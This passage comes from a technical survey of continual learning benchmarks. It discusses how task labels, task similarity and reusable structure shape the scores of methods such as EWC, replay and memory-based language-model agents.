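In the domain-incremental condition, EWC scores 64.0% on split MNIST and 94.3% on permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels differently. Learning without Forgetting beats EWC by 7.5 points on split MNIST but trails it by 22 points on permuted MNIST, where it does worse even than plain training. Learning without Forgetting uses current images in place of old ones, which works passably when a 2 stands in for a 0. Images scrambled in different ways have nothing in common, so the old network's outputs on the new images are of little use. Which method does best therefore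 depends on how similar the tasks are, as well as on whether the benchmark withholds the task label.

Farquhar and Gal object to permuted MNIST because a network is uncertain on a new scrambling of the pixels, whereas in ordinary life new situations look confusingly like old ones and lead to confident mistakes. They compare the scrambling to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover each time it reaches new terrain. Almost every proposed method had done well on the benchmark, which they take as a sign of its weakness.

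In the permuted results, EWC gains little from the label, scoring 94.7% with it and 94.3% without. Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that the networks were using the label in the wrong place. Each network used it to pick an output head, but knowledge of the scrambling should be more useful close to the input. They therefore switched off a different random subset of hidden units for each task, so that the label affected the inner layers instead. EWC rose to 96.9%, plain training from 81.8% to 90.4%, and Learning without Forgetting from 69.8% to 84.2%. Two laboratories that both report giving the label may therefore have given their networks quite different amounts of help.

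### What a labelled test can hide

Much of the early evidence for regularisation methods came from split MNIST with a separate head for each pair of digits. Farquhar and Gal argue that this design made the methods appear to solve a problem that they had not solved. In their example, a network that has learned four pairs sees a 1. With a shared output layer, it may answer 7, which has a similar shape and which it learned more recently. With separate heads, it cannot make this mistake, because the evaluator selects the head that covers only 0 and 1.

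Farquhar and Gal propose five requirements for a test. Later tasks should resemble earlier ones, the tasks should share an output head, the learner should not be given task labels at test time, it should not be able to retrain freely on old tasks, and there should be more than two tasks. At the time, no regularisation method had done well on a test that met all five. Farquhar and Gal recommend split MNIST with one shared output layer as the simplest test that meets them. They also replaced the digits with pictures of clothing to see whether harder images would make up for a weak design. Some scores fell, but the tests that gave task labels still did not separate the methods clearly.

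Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, instead tested how well very simple methods would do. They ran split MNIST ten times under each of the three conditions, using a network the same size as van de Ven and Tolias's. One baseline was plain sequential training with a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Most researchers used Adam, but Hsu and colleagues also tried Adagrad, which takes smaller and smaller steps on weights that earlier training has already changed a lot.

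| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training with Adam | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Plain training with Adagrad | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| L2 (equal penalty on all weights) | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Replay of about 1,100 stored images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Replay of about 4,400 stored images | 99.6 | 97.1 | 95.6 |
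| Joint training | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

When the task label was given, switching from Adam to Adagrad helped as much as adding EWC's penalty. A comparison of EWC with Adam alone would therefore have attributed to the penalty a gain of four points that Adagrad achieves without it. EWC also needs a signal when a task ends, which Adagrad does not. Hsu and colleagues conclude that EWC's practical advantage over Adagrad is doubtful, though they found that its online variant and Synaptic Intelligence beat Adagrad on permuted MNIST in the class-incremental condition, where all three did badly.

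The simple replay baseline keeps a random selection of old images and mixes them in equal parts with new ones. Hsu and colleagues gave it the same amount of extra memory that online EWC uses to record which weights are important. That is enough for about 1,100 images, or 4,400 if each pixel is encoded more crudely. In the class-incremental condition, the baseline scored more than 70 points above EWC and about as well as methods that train a generator.

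The pattern also holds for networks that process sequences. In *Continual Learning for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cossu, Carta and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry a summary forward, on recordings of spoken words, with two new words in each of ten tasks. With a shared output layer, plain training and EWC both finished at 10% accuracy, the score of a network that classifies only the latest pair correctly. Replay reached 73% and joint training 89%. With a separate output layer for each pair, even plain training preserved most of what the network had learned.

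Cossu and colleagues say researchers should never draw general conclusions about continual learning methods from tests that tell the learner which task it faces. Such tests can still support conclusions about settings where that information is available. They are weak for comparing methods because plain training already does so well on them that good and mediocre methods are hard to tell apart.

### Five ways to tell an agent its task

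A classifier identifies its task from a task number or a choice of output head. An agent acting in an environment can identify its task in more ways, some of which the designer may not intend.

- An identity code is an extra input that numbers the tasks. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, feed such a code to both the actor and the critic of some of their agents.
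- A separate output head gives the same information, provided that the evaluator chooses the head, as in Continual World.
- An announced boundary reveals that the task has changed without revealing what it has changed to. It need not be an explicit signal. Meinert and colleagues note that the end of an episode can also show an agent when to consolidate what it knows or to switch behaviour.
- A distinctive observation gives the task away by itself, as when only one task has a window in view.
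- An instruction states what a person wants. In a test that repeats the same ten sentences for the same ten tasks, the sentences would work much like an identity code.

These forms of task information are not interchangeable. Knowing the task boundaries is enough for EWC but not for PackNet. An agent given an identity code but no protection against forgetting may know which task it faces and still lose the ability to perform it.

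### An agent that works out the task for itself

Caccia and colleagues asked in 2022 whether an agent might do better without the task label. They reasoned that an agent with a label can memorise a separate solution for each task, while an agent without one has to learn how to adapt. In their example, a robot given labels would learn the best grip for each object, but without them it would learn a general way of gripping and adjust it as it felt the object's weight and shape. They expected the general approach to do better when there were many tasks, complex observations or little training data.

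Formally, they treat the task as a hidden part of the environment's state. A single observation $s_t$ does not reveal it, so the agent chooses its action from everything it has experienced so far:

$$\text{action at } t \;\sim\; \pi(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1},\; r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

$a$ stands for actions and $r$ for rewards. In the 3RL agent, a recurrent network summarizes this history for the actor and critic. The agent learns with soft actor-critic and replays stored experience from earlier tasks.

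Agents with a separate head for each task receive a task label, but they also have more weights. Caccia and colleagues therefore built a control with the same heads and no label, which uses the most confident actor head and the critic head that predicts the most reward. Any advantage of the labelled version over this control must come from the label, not the extra capacity.

On an artificial problem, finding the maximum of a mathematical function, 3RL was more robust than the other methods to cuts in training data and computation and to added dimensions. In the hardest settings it outperformed a version of 3RL trained on all the tasks together. On robot tasks from Meta-World, the collection that supplies Continual World, it outperformed the other continual learning methods and matched its jointly trained version. The recurrent network's internal states kept changing during each attempt, long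 after it could have identified the task. Caccia and colleagues take this as a sign that the network gave the agent useful local information as well as an estimate of the task.

The robot tasks suit this approach because they share components such as reaching and grasping, and a few steps of movement are enough to tell them apart. Each hidden task also lasts for a fixed number of steps and never returns during training, and the agent's actions do not affect when it changes. The problem would be harder if the agent's own behaviour could change the task, as a cell's growth does in AgarCL.

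Later work did not quickly build on this result. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, still describes progress without task labels as limited, mainly because reinforcement-learning agents struggle to recognise that the task has changed. When reward falls, an agent cannot easily tell whether the environment has changed or its own exploration has gone badly. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* finds that most methods assume given tasks, clear boundaries and an environment that stays the same within a task, though it also cites work that detects changes statistically while the agent learns. By 2026 some researchers had made the missing label a rule of the test rather than a research question, as in Meinert and colleagues' protocol and in AgarCL.

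These studies are awkward to compare because they use "task-aware" in different senses. The 2025 review uses it for a learner that is told when the task changes, while Caccia and colleagues use it for a learner that sees the task's label.

Detecting a change can be easier in classification. Farquhar and Gal measured how uncertain a network trained with generative replay was about each batch of new images. Its uncertainty jumped at the start of every new task, so a simple threshold would have been enough to detect the boundaries. The test used separate sets of clothing pictures and switched between them abruptly. A gradual change might not produce a jump.

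### When a stored lesson reaches the wrong task

A language-model agent with frozen weights can apply a lesson from one kind of task to another where the lesson is wrong, although it cannot overwrite an old skill the way a classifier does. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (September 2026), Cheng, Du and colleagues measured how much damage these misapplied lessons do and how much of it a task label prevents.

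The agent repairs faulty programs from nine families, each with its own kind of fault, such as getting the ends of a number range wrong (the "boundary" family) or putting a list in the wrong order. A run has 12 rounds, and some families appear more than once. In each round the agent repairs four programs, and a second copy of the model uses the visible errors to write a new skill, an instruction of up to 360 characters. The system then tries the old and new skills on fresh programs and adopts the new one only if it clearly helps on the current family and does no harm on families from earlier rounds. After each round, hidden tests score the agent on all nine families, including those it has not seen yet.

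In the first experiment, the agent adopted exactly one skill in each of eight runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next, always in the first round and always for boundary faults. One of these skills was the rule that a program should include both limits when counting values between a lower and an upper limit. Cheng and colleagues scored the same skills in two ways. With global memory, the agent received the skill on every task, and with family-specific memory, only on boundary tasks. They calculated the family-specific score without running the model again, by counting the repairs it had already made with the skill on boundary tasks and without the skill on all the others.

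An agent that never updated its memory scored 0.775, averaged over the whole run. The skills lowered this to 0.713 when the agent used them everywhere and raised it to 0.816 when it used them only on boundary tasks. Global use improved boundary repairs by 0.398 but lowered scores by 0.461 on programs with missing values and by 0.234 on rotations. The system's safety check could not have caught this because it tests new skills against families from earlier rounds, and in the first round there are none.

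The skills, repairs and decisions to adopt were identical, so only the scope of retrieval can explain the difference between 0.713 and 0.816. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often retrieval scope matters, because all eight skills concern the same family. When Cheng and colleagues let each of the nine families come first in turn, the agent adopted only five skills in 18 runs, and the advantage of family-specific memory shrank to 0.041, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.107.

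They then ran 27 complete sequences in varied orders, letting each agent's memory develop in its own way. An update counted as harmful if it lowered the next hidden score.

| Memory | Average score | Skills adopted | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.793 | | |
| One skill for all tasks | 0.785 | 12 | 6 |
| One skill per family, family given | 0.848 | 63 | 0 |
| One skill per family, family guessed by a classifier | 0.810 | 46 | 8 |
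| Up to nine skills, chosen by shared words | 0.822 | 49 | 8 |

The third row is a task-incremental test, in which the memory receives each program's family from the benchmark's task list. Nobody supplies such a list in ordinary repair work. In the fourth row, a trained classifier predicted the family from the form of each program's inputs and outputs. This version kept only about a third of the gain over an agent without updates. On the 486 final test tasks, it retrieved the right skill 91 times and a wrong one 43 times, and it used the starting instruction on the other 352. The fifth row ignores families during retrieval and picks the stored skill that shares the most words with the task description. It did somewhat better than the classifier but worse than the given labels.

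Retrieving the wrong skill is worse than retrieving none. With the final memories fixed, Cheng and colleagues deliberately gave the agent skills from the wrong families. It scored 0.686, compared with 0.764 with the starting instruction and 0.862 with the right skill. A memory system that has to infer the task would therefore do better to retrieve nothing in doubtful cases, provided it can identify them.

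Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a model could pick out the relevant skill itself. They put every stored skill in the prompt, tagged by family, and told the model to apply only the relevant rules. Over the full sequences, this did worse by 0.056 than supplying only the matching skill. With the final memories held fixed, the gap was 0.028, and the interval almost reached zero.

The benefit of task labels depended on the model. Cheng and colleagues repeated the main comparison with GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.909 without any updates and 0.914 with either global or family-specific memory. It adopted only one or two skills across all 27 sequences, so it had almost nothing to misapply. Labels helped in the Qwen runs because that model could learn from its notes but could also do worse by misapplying them. A benchmark with harder faults might produce the same interference in a stronger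 model.

### Many jobs do come with a label

A defender of labelled tests can point out that people usually know which task they are doing. Van de Ven and colleagues give learning several sports or musical instruments as examples of task-incremental learning, and a person playing an instrument knows which one it is. In such cases, withholding the label would make the test harder without making it more realistic.

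They also give examples of the other two conditions. A system that recognises objects indoors and then outdoors, or a driver who learns to cope with rain after learning in sunshine, faces the domain-incremental problem. The context changes, but the possible answers stay the same and the learner does not need to identify the context. A system that learns cats and dogs and later cows and horses faces the class-incremental problem if it must then tell a cat from a cow.

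Cossu and colleagues believe that task labels are missing in the vast majority of applications, with machine translation among the exceptions. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, think that in many settings learners, including animals, know their task from outside cues or by inference. Neither group counts cases, so how common each situation is remains a matter of judgement.

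When the learner is given the task label, forgetting is a poor thing to test for. Farquhar and Gal point out that anyone who always knows the task could train a separate model for each one, which would usually work better than continual learning. Van de Ven and colleagues tested this in their 2022 comparison by dividing the available weights among ten small networks, one for each task of split CIFAR-100, and using the label to choose between them. This system scored 76.8%. Only two of the eight continual learning methods they tested with the label scored higher, Learning without Forgetting at 78.6% and a form of generative replay at 79.1%. EWC scored 76.3%. All eight would look successful if compared only with plain training, which scored 61.4%.

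Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that researchers demand too little of methods in tests that tell the learner which task it faces. Training a separate network for each task avoids forgetting entirely, so a method can improve on this only if learning one task helps with another or if the method uses fewer resources.

A task label does not make the learning easy either. Shan and colleagues analysed mathematically a network that learns two tasks with separate heads, under a very strong penalty on changes to the shared weights. The result depends on the number of training examples per hidden unit. Below one, the network can learn the second task in the new head without changing its shared weights, so it forgets nothing. Above a critical number, which is higher for less similar tasks, it learns the second task and partly forgets the first. In between, it remembers the first task perfectly and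 fits the second task's training examples but fails completely on new ones, a failure that an evaluator who measured only forgetting would miss.

Real work also mixes the conditions. A coding agent normally knows which repository it is working in, but nobody tells it that a bug belongs to the boundary family or that the maintainers changed a convention last week. Van de Ven and colleagues allow several things to vary at once, each under its own condition. A benchmark could therefore tell a coding agent the repository's name but not the kind of bug.

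## How alike the tasks are

Learning without Forgetting did better than EWC on split MNIST and worse on permuted MNIST because the tasks in the two benchmarks are related differently. The tasks in every benchmark are related in some way, whether or not its designers measure it.

### Two tasks with one example each

With two small linear-regression tasks, we can calculate the effect of similarity exactly. Given an input $x$, the learner outputs $w \cdot x$, the sum of the input's numbers after each is multiplied by a weight. Each task has one training example. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are vectors of length 1 separated by an angle $\theta$, so a small angle means that the inputs are alike. A single set of weights, $w^*$, fits both examples exactly, so the tasks do not conflict.

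Let $e = w - w^*$ be the error in the weights. The learner's mistake on an example is $e \cdot x$, and its loss is the square of this. Gradient descent on a single example moves the weights only along that example's input. Training on a one-example task to zero loss therefore removes the part of $e$ along that input and leaves the rest unchanged.

1. After training on task 1, $e$ is at right angles to $x_1$, and the loss on task 1 is zero. Suppose that the remaining error has length 1 and lies in the plane of the two inputs.
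2. Because $e$ is at right angles to $x_1$, the size of its component along $x_2$ is $\sin\theta$. This is the size of the learner's mistake on task 2.
3. Training on task 2 corrects the mistake by moving the weights a distance $\sin\theta$ along $x_2$.
4. A move along $x_2$ changes the answer to task 1 by $\cos\theta$ times its length, so the learner now makes a mistake of size $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ on task 1.

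Squaring the last figure gives

$$\text{loss on task 1 after task 2} = \cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

Here $\sin\theta$ measures the learner's error on the new task, and $\cos\theta$ measures how much of the correction also affects the old one.

| Angle | Loss on task 2 before training on it | Loss on task 1 after training on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.19 |
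| 45° | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 |

When the angle between the two tasks is 0°, the learner already knows task 2, so training on it changes nothing. At 90°, the learner is completely wrong about task 2, but correcting this does not affect task 1. Forgetting is worst at 45°, where the learner has a lot to correct and much of the correction also affects task 1.

Which learners score well also depends on the angle. A learner that stopped learning after task 1 would keep its task 1 loss at zero, and its task 2 loss would be the value in the middle column. At 10° that value is 0.030, while plain sequential training ends with a loss of 0.029 on task 1 and zero on task 2, so the two learners would score almost the same on a benchmark of nearly identical tasks. At 90° plain training finishes with zero loss on both tasks, so even the best method for protecting old knowledge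 could only tie with it. Such methods are useful only at the angles in between.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove a general version for tasks with many examples. Their motivating case is a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car that learns in one country at a time, so its job stays the same while the streets change. Each task covers several directions, so there are several angles between any two tasks. They show that the learner forgets nothing, whatever the right answers are, exactly when every one of those angles is 0° or 90°. Their formula for two tasks has an extra factor of ½ because they average the loss over both tasks and the loss on the newer one is zero.

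The angle that causes the most forgetting gets smaller if the learner alternates between the two tasks. After ten rounds, the loss on task 1 is $(\cos^2\theta)^{19}\sin^2\theta$. At 45° that is about a millionth, and the largest value, 0.019, occurs near 13°. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each return visit also undoes little of it. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues implied that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a looser bound in that analysis and find that the claim can hold only after several rounds.

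A chain of small changes can do more harm than one large change. In the two-example setting, jumping straight to an input at 90° does not raise the loss on task 1. If the learner instead gets there in nine steps of 10°, training to zero loss at each, every step shortens the error vector by only 1.5% but rotates it by 10°, until it points along $x_1$. The loss on task 1 is then 0.76. Evron and colleagues use the same idea to build long sequences in which each task resembles the one before it, yet the learner ends up forgetting almost everything. Checking only that neighbouring tasks are alike would not reveal this problem.

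All of this assumes that one setting of the weights solves every task and that the learner trains to zero error each time, but real networks may not meet either condition.

### Alike in their inputs or in their answers

Evron and colleagues change the inputs and keep the rule that links them to answers. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) changes the rule and draws its inputs from the same random source throughout. A fixed "teacher" network supplies the right answers for each task, and a "student" network learns to copy one teacher and then another. Each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student has room for both. The student also has a separate output head for each teacher, which makes this a task-incremental test. Task similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' hidden-layer weights.

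The student forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can easily use one hidden unit for each teacher when the teachers are unrelated, but that partly similar teachers are harder to separate.

Similarity had a different effect on learning the second task. The more alike the two teachers were, the faster the student improved just after the switch. Later the students reached a plateau, and only those whose teachers were nearly unrelated began improving again. A student starting from random weights would have learned the second task without trouble, so training on a similar teacher had given the others a worse starting point.

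Lee and colleagues then simulated much wider networks, where they could vary two kinds of similarity separately. Tasks can share features, which are what the hidden layer detects, or a readout, which is how the output layer combines those features. Sorting digits into odd and even, then into small and large, could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but could use the same readout. At most fixed levels of one kind of similarity, forgetting again peaked at an intermediate level of the other. Forgetting at the worst moment after the switch was lowest with unrelated features and identical readouts, while forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical.

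Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same peak in image networks after two of their experiments seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, and then learned either another pair of objects or a pair of animals. It forgot less when the second pair was also objects. In the other, a network learned four classes at once, two animals and two objects, and then trained further on two objects. This time it forgot more about the similar classes, losing more accuracy on objects than on animals.

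Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned as well as on the images. Training a network only to tell ships from trucks does not require it to represent animals differently from objects. Its representations of new images are all fairly similar to those of the ships and trucks, and training on the less similar ones causes more forgetting. A network trained to separate animals from objects represents the two groups so differently that training on one causes little forgetting of the other.

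Ramasesh and colleagues ran two tests of how task similarity affects forgetting. They first added an "other" category to the first task, filled with images from classes in neither task. This pushed the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less. They also blended the images and labels of the second task with those of the first in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

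A simplified model accounts for the pattern. It freezes the features after the first task and trains only the last layer. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the output for an old image $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

The sum runs over the new images $x'$. $\Theta(x,x')$ is the overlap between the features of the old image and the new one, and the last factor is the error signal on the new image. These correspond to $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ in the two-example case. Forgetting occurs only when both are nonzero. The overlap vanishes when the tasks are least alike, and the error signal vanishes when they are most alike.

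A benchmark designer cannot tell from the task list how similar two tasks are, because the same pair may be similar for one network and dissimilar for another that started with a different task.

*Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (Hiratani, 2024) separates the similarity of tasks' inputs from the similarity of their readouts, using a linear teacher-student model whose inputs depend on a few hidden variables. In this model, similar inputs with dissimilar readouts are catastrophic, while dissimilar inputs with similar readouts are relatively benign. The two-example calculation leaves out the catastrophic case because it assumes that both tasks share a solution. If the two inputs were the same but the right answers differed, training on task 2 would replace the answer to task 1.

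Hiratani's analysis also suggests that task similarity affects which methods look good. A penalty on weight changes that uses the full Fisher information matrix is robust however similar the tasks are. EWC's penalty, which uses only the diagonal of that matrix, is much less robust, and so is a penalty that protects all weights equally.

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the importance matrix, because the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights and is too big to use for large networks. Suppose task 1 has the input (0.6, 0.8). Moving the weights a distance of 1 along this input changes the answer, while moving them the same distance at right angles to it, along (0.8, −0.6), does not. The full matrix gives the harmful move a penalty of 1 and the harmless one a penalty of 0. EWC treats each weight separately, with importances of 0.36 and 0.64, and gives penalties of 0.54 and 0.46. Because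 these are nearly equal, EWC hinders learning that would have done no harm. A test on tasks that need much the same weights is therefore harder for EWC than one on unrelated tasks, even if both have the same number of tasks and the same labels.

### New subjects or changed facts

The right answer to a familiar question often changes in the real world but rarely does in the classic image benchmarks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares this kind of change with others. The researchers ran eight methods on the language model Qwen3-8B and varied only how each stage of training related to the next.

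The methods store what they learn in different places. GEPA and ACE leave the weights unchanged and rewrite text in the prompt, which takes the form of instructions in GEPA and a playbook in ACE. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT also fine-tunes, but pulls the model towards the outputs it gave at the end of the previous stage, much as Learning without Forgetting does. SDPO likewise trains the model on material from its own previous version. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and reinforces those that earn more reward. Cartridges and In-place TTT compress material into small additions or temporary adjustments to the network.

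| What changes between stages | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance questions, then biology | SDFT, SDPO | GEPA, ACE |
| Some facts, while most stay true | GRPO | SDFT, SDPO |
| A weak pattern that shifts from year to year | SDFT, Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA, ACE |

In the first setting, GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage and lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's.

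The second setting used four monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each stage the methods learned 500 facts that had changed since the previous copy, and they were also tested on facts that had stayed the same throughout. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 at the last stage, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained less, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model, but its score on the unchanged facts did not fall. It makes sense that a method that pulls a model towards its old answers would struggle when some of those answers have become wrong, but it is less clear why SDFT also did worse on facts that had not changed.

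In the third setting, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise in the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. GRPO got worse on both past and future years because it reinforces whatever gets rewarded, and here the reward is mostly noise. SDFT's accuracy on future years climbed to about 0.62. Fewer future years are left to test as training moves forward, so part of that rise may come from which years remained.

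The study also includes chains of tasks in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying the renamed label to an email. In these chains, the agent's earlier actions change what it faces next. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.0%. Both gains shrank towards zero on ten-step chains.

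SDFT would rank first on a benchmark that only moved between subjects and near the bottom on one that only revised facts. The scores on changed facts are all low and come from one small model with its reasoning mode off, so the exact ranking may not hold for larger models. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns against reading its results as a ranking of algorithms.

### Streams with something to reuse

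An agent with frozen weights cannot overwrite an old skill, so moderately similar tasks do not harm it in the way the theory describes. Similarity matters to such an agent because it determines whether notes from one task help with the next. CL-Bench therefore includes only sequences whose problems share a hidden structure.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) tests this directly. It compares "compositional" streams, in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with "naive" streams that do not guarantee any reuse. The tasks cover coding, in-depth research and language reasoning. The agents differ only in their memory, and the model's weights do not change.

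The memory designs were hard to tell apart on the naive streams but differed more clearly in plasticity on the compositional ones. A researcher who tested them only on a naive stream might conclude that they were all equally good, when the stream had contained nothing worth remembering. Naive streams are still useful, because Shu and colleagues found that memory often brought little gain there and could make an agent worse, which a stream full of reusable material would tend to hide.

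It is hard to build a stream in which earlier tasks help with later ones. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, drawn from a pool of about 30,000 existing benchmark tasks. A language model listed the skills that each task needs, then judged for sampled pairs of tasks which one would help with the other. An algorithm turned these judgements into an order that puts easier tasks first and favours tasks that could help with many later ones. Two people checked 400 of the judgements and agreed with 89% of them.

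Guan and colleagues found that, in the designed order, the previous five tasks had already called for an average of 25.7% of the core skills that a task needs, compared with 20.4% in a random order of the same tasks. The designed order therefore added about five percentage points, and most of the overlap came from drawing all 100 tasks from one field. Guan and colleagues used two automatic methods to decide when two skills count as the same. Both found more overlap in the designed order than in random ones, but of all the matches that either method found, both found only 18%. The overall finding holds under either method, but neither is reliable enough to show that one particular task prepares an agent for another.

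Agents that carried experience forward through these streams received feedback after every task and could add to or revise a library of written skills. Across three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7) and five fields, this raised the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and by 0.071 overall.

To test whether the skills themselves mattered, Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 in three fields with the same history and feedback but no skill library. The average scores were 0.469 without experience, 0.585 with plain history, and 0.582 with history and the skill library.

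The two methods tied overall, but each did better on a different kind of task. On tasks with a short exact answer, the skill library did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, the plain history did better in five of six. *SkillLearnBench* (April 2026) reports a similar pattern. It tests four ways of generating skills and finds that they help most on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow and can do harm on open-ended ones. The mix of tasks in a benchmark can therefore affect which method wins.

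All twelve differences within ContinualSkillBench are small, though, at less than 0.1. In finance, each model's lead on exact answers is one task, since the scores correspond to three, four or five correct answers out of 11.

### One practice task is enough

The most deliberate form of reuse is to build hard tasks out of easy ones. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated home. A basic task, such as putting a cup on the table, combines two simple actions, while an advanced task, such as tidying a room, combines four, taken from two to four categories of basic task. At each step, the agent sees a picture from its own viewpoint and picks its next move from a list that includes detours and currently impossible moves.

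Before each advanced task, the agent completes two related basic tasks. It then keeps either the full record of them (the ICL column below) or only its own short summary (the skills column). The table gives the percentage of the 100 advanced tasks that each agent completed in October 2026.

| Agent software | Model | No practice | ICL | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 8 | 44 | 33 |
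| Hermes | GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 16 | 34 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Flash | 5 | 35 | 38 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Terra | 12 | 39 | 22 |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash | 4 | 34 | 33 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 52 | 26 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 | 31 | 25 |

Practice helped every agent, raising the average completion rate from about 8% to 35% with the full record and 30% with the summary. The full record did better in five of the eight rows and the summary in three, with no obvious pattern. Practice still helped as the tasks got longer. With six simple actions per advanced task, Hermes with Qwen3.8-Flash completed 4% of tasks without practice, 32% with the full record and 26% with the summary.

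Huang and colleagues read this as evidence that agents recombine skills from basic tasks, but their own further experiment makes that doubtful. They varied the number of practice tasks from zero to six for two of the agents, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first task. Success rates rose from 8–10% to 28–40%, then varied without a clear trend. One basic task contains only two simple actions, while an advanced task needs four, from at least two categories, so a single practice task cannot have taught an agent all the pieces it went on to combine.

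Practice could have taught the agents the rules of the simulation. Every simple action takes three steps, such as walking to a cup, looking at it and picking it up, and an agent that has seen this once can apply it everywhere. The error analysis fits this explanation, because practice cut the rate at which Qwen3.8-Flash agents chose impossible moves by 13 to 20 percentage points. The main comparison always uses related practice tasks, so it cannot separate knowledge of the rules from knowledge of the parts. Giving the agents unrelated practice tasks first would separate the two, since those tasks teach the rules equally well.

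### Who decides what can be reused

A benchmark cannot detect learning unless its tasks share reusable structure. But the designer's choice of structure can unintentionally favour one method. If the tasks repeat fixed workflows, a memory that stores workflows will do well. If they share scattered facts, a searchable archive has the advantage. If the stream is short enough to fit in the model's input, keeping the whole conversation may beat both.

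Asawa and colleagues criticize both SkillLearnBench and LifelongAgentBench because the designers listed the skills in advance, so the agent never has to discover what there is to learn. EmbodiedCLBench also helps its agents, by choosing the relevant practice for each advanced task. In ordinary work, agents would have to make that choice themselves, just as the program-repair agents had to guess the family of each fault to retrieve the right lesson.

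Guan and colleagues organised each of their streams around three core skills and ordered the tasks by how skills might transfer. This design should favour an agent with a skill library, yet the library only tied with plain history. That tie is better evidence against skill libraries than the same result on a neutral stream would be. A win for the library would have been hard to interpret, because the design of the streams might have explained it.

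Shu and colleagues run each method on both kinds of stream, which guards against testing only on tasks with nothing to reuse or only on tasks that suit one method's way of reusing experience. Evaluators could extend this with an approach like Ramasesh and colleagues' blended images, running the same agents at several degrees of task overlap and plotting the results as a curve. The curve would show where each method starts to help and where it starts to hurt. Office tasks can't be blended as neatly as photographs, but an evaluator could vary the share of later tasks that depend on an earlier one.

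Another option is to use tasks that are already related in the real world. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* mentions two benchmarks that come close to this. FutureSim asks agents to forecast events from news released in date order, and SWE-Bench-CL arranges software problems by project. The Wikipedia revisions and annual reports in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* work in the same way. Wikipedia's editors did not make those revisions to test memory systems. However, the designer can no longer adjust the overlap between tasks, and a stream of real events may offer as little to reuse as a naive one.

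## Task order, returning tasks and the timing of tests

A typical benchmark presents each task once, in one order, and tests the learner after each task. Changing any part of this schedule can change the scores, even if the tasks stay the same.

### One order among millions

Five tasks have 120 possible orders and ten tasks have 3,628,800, so a score from one sequence samples only one of many orders. Running every order is rarely possible. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan, 2026) reports that one run of a replay method on split MNIST took 28.3 seconds. At that speed, running all 120 orders of split MNIST's five tasks would take about an hour, while 3,628,800 runs would take more than three years.

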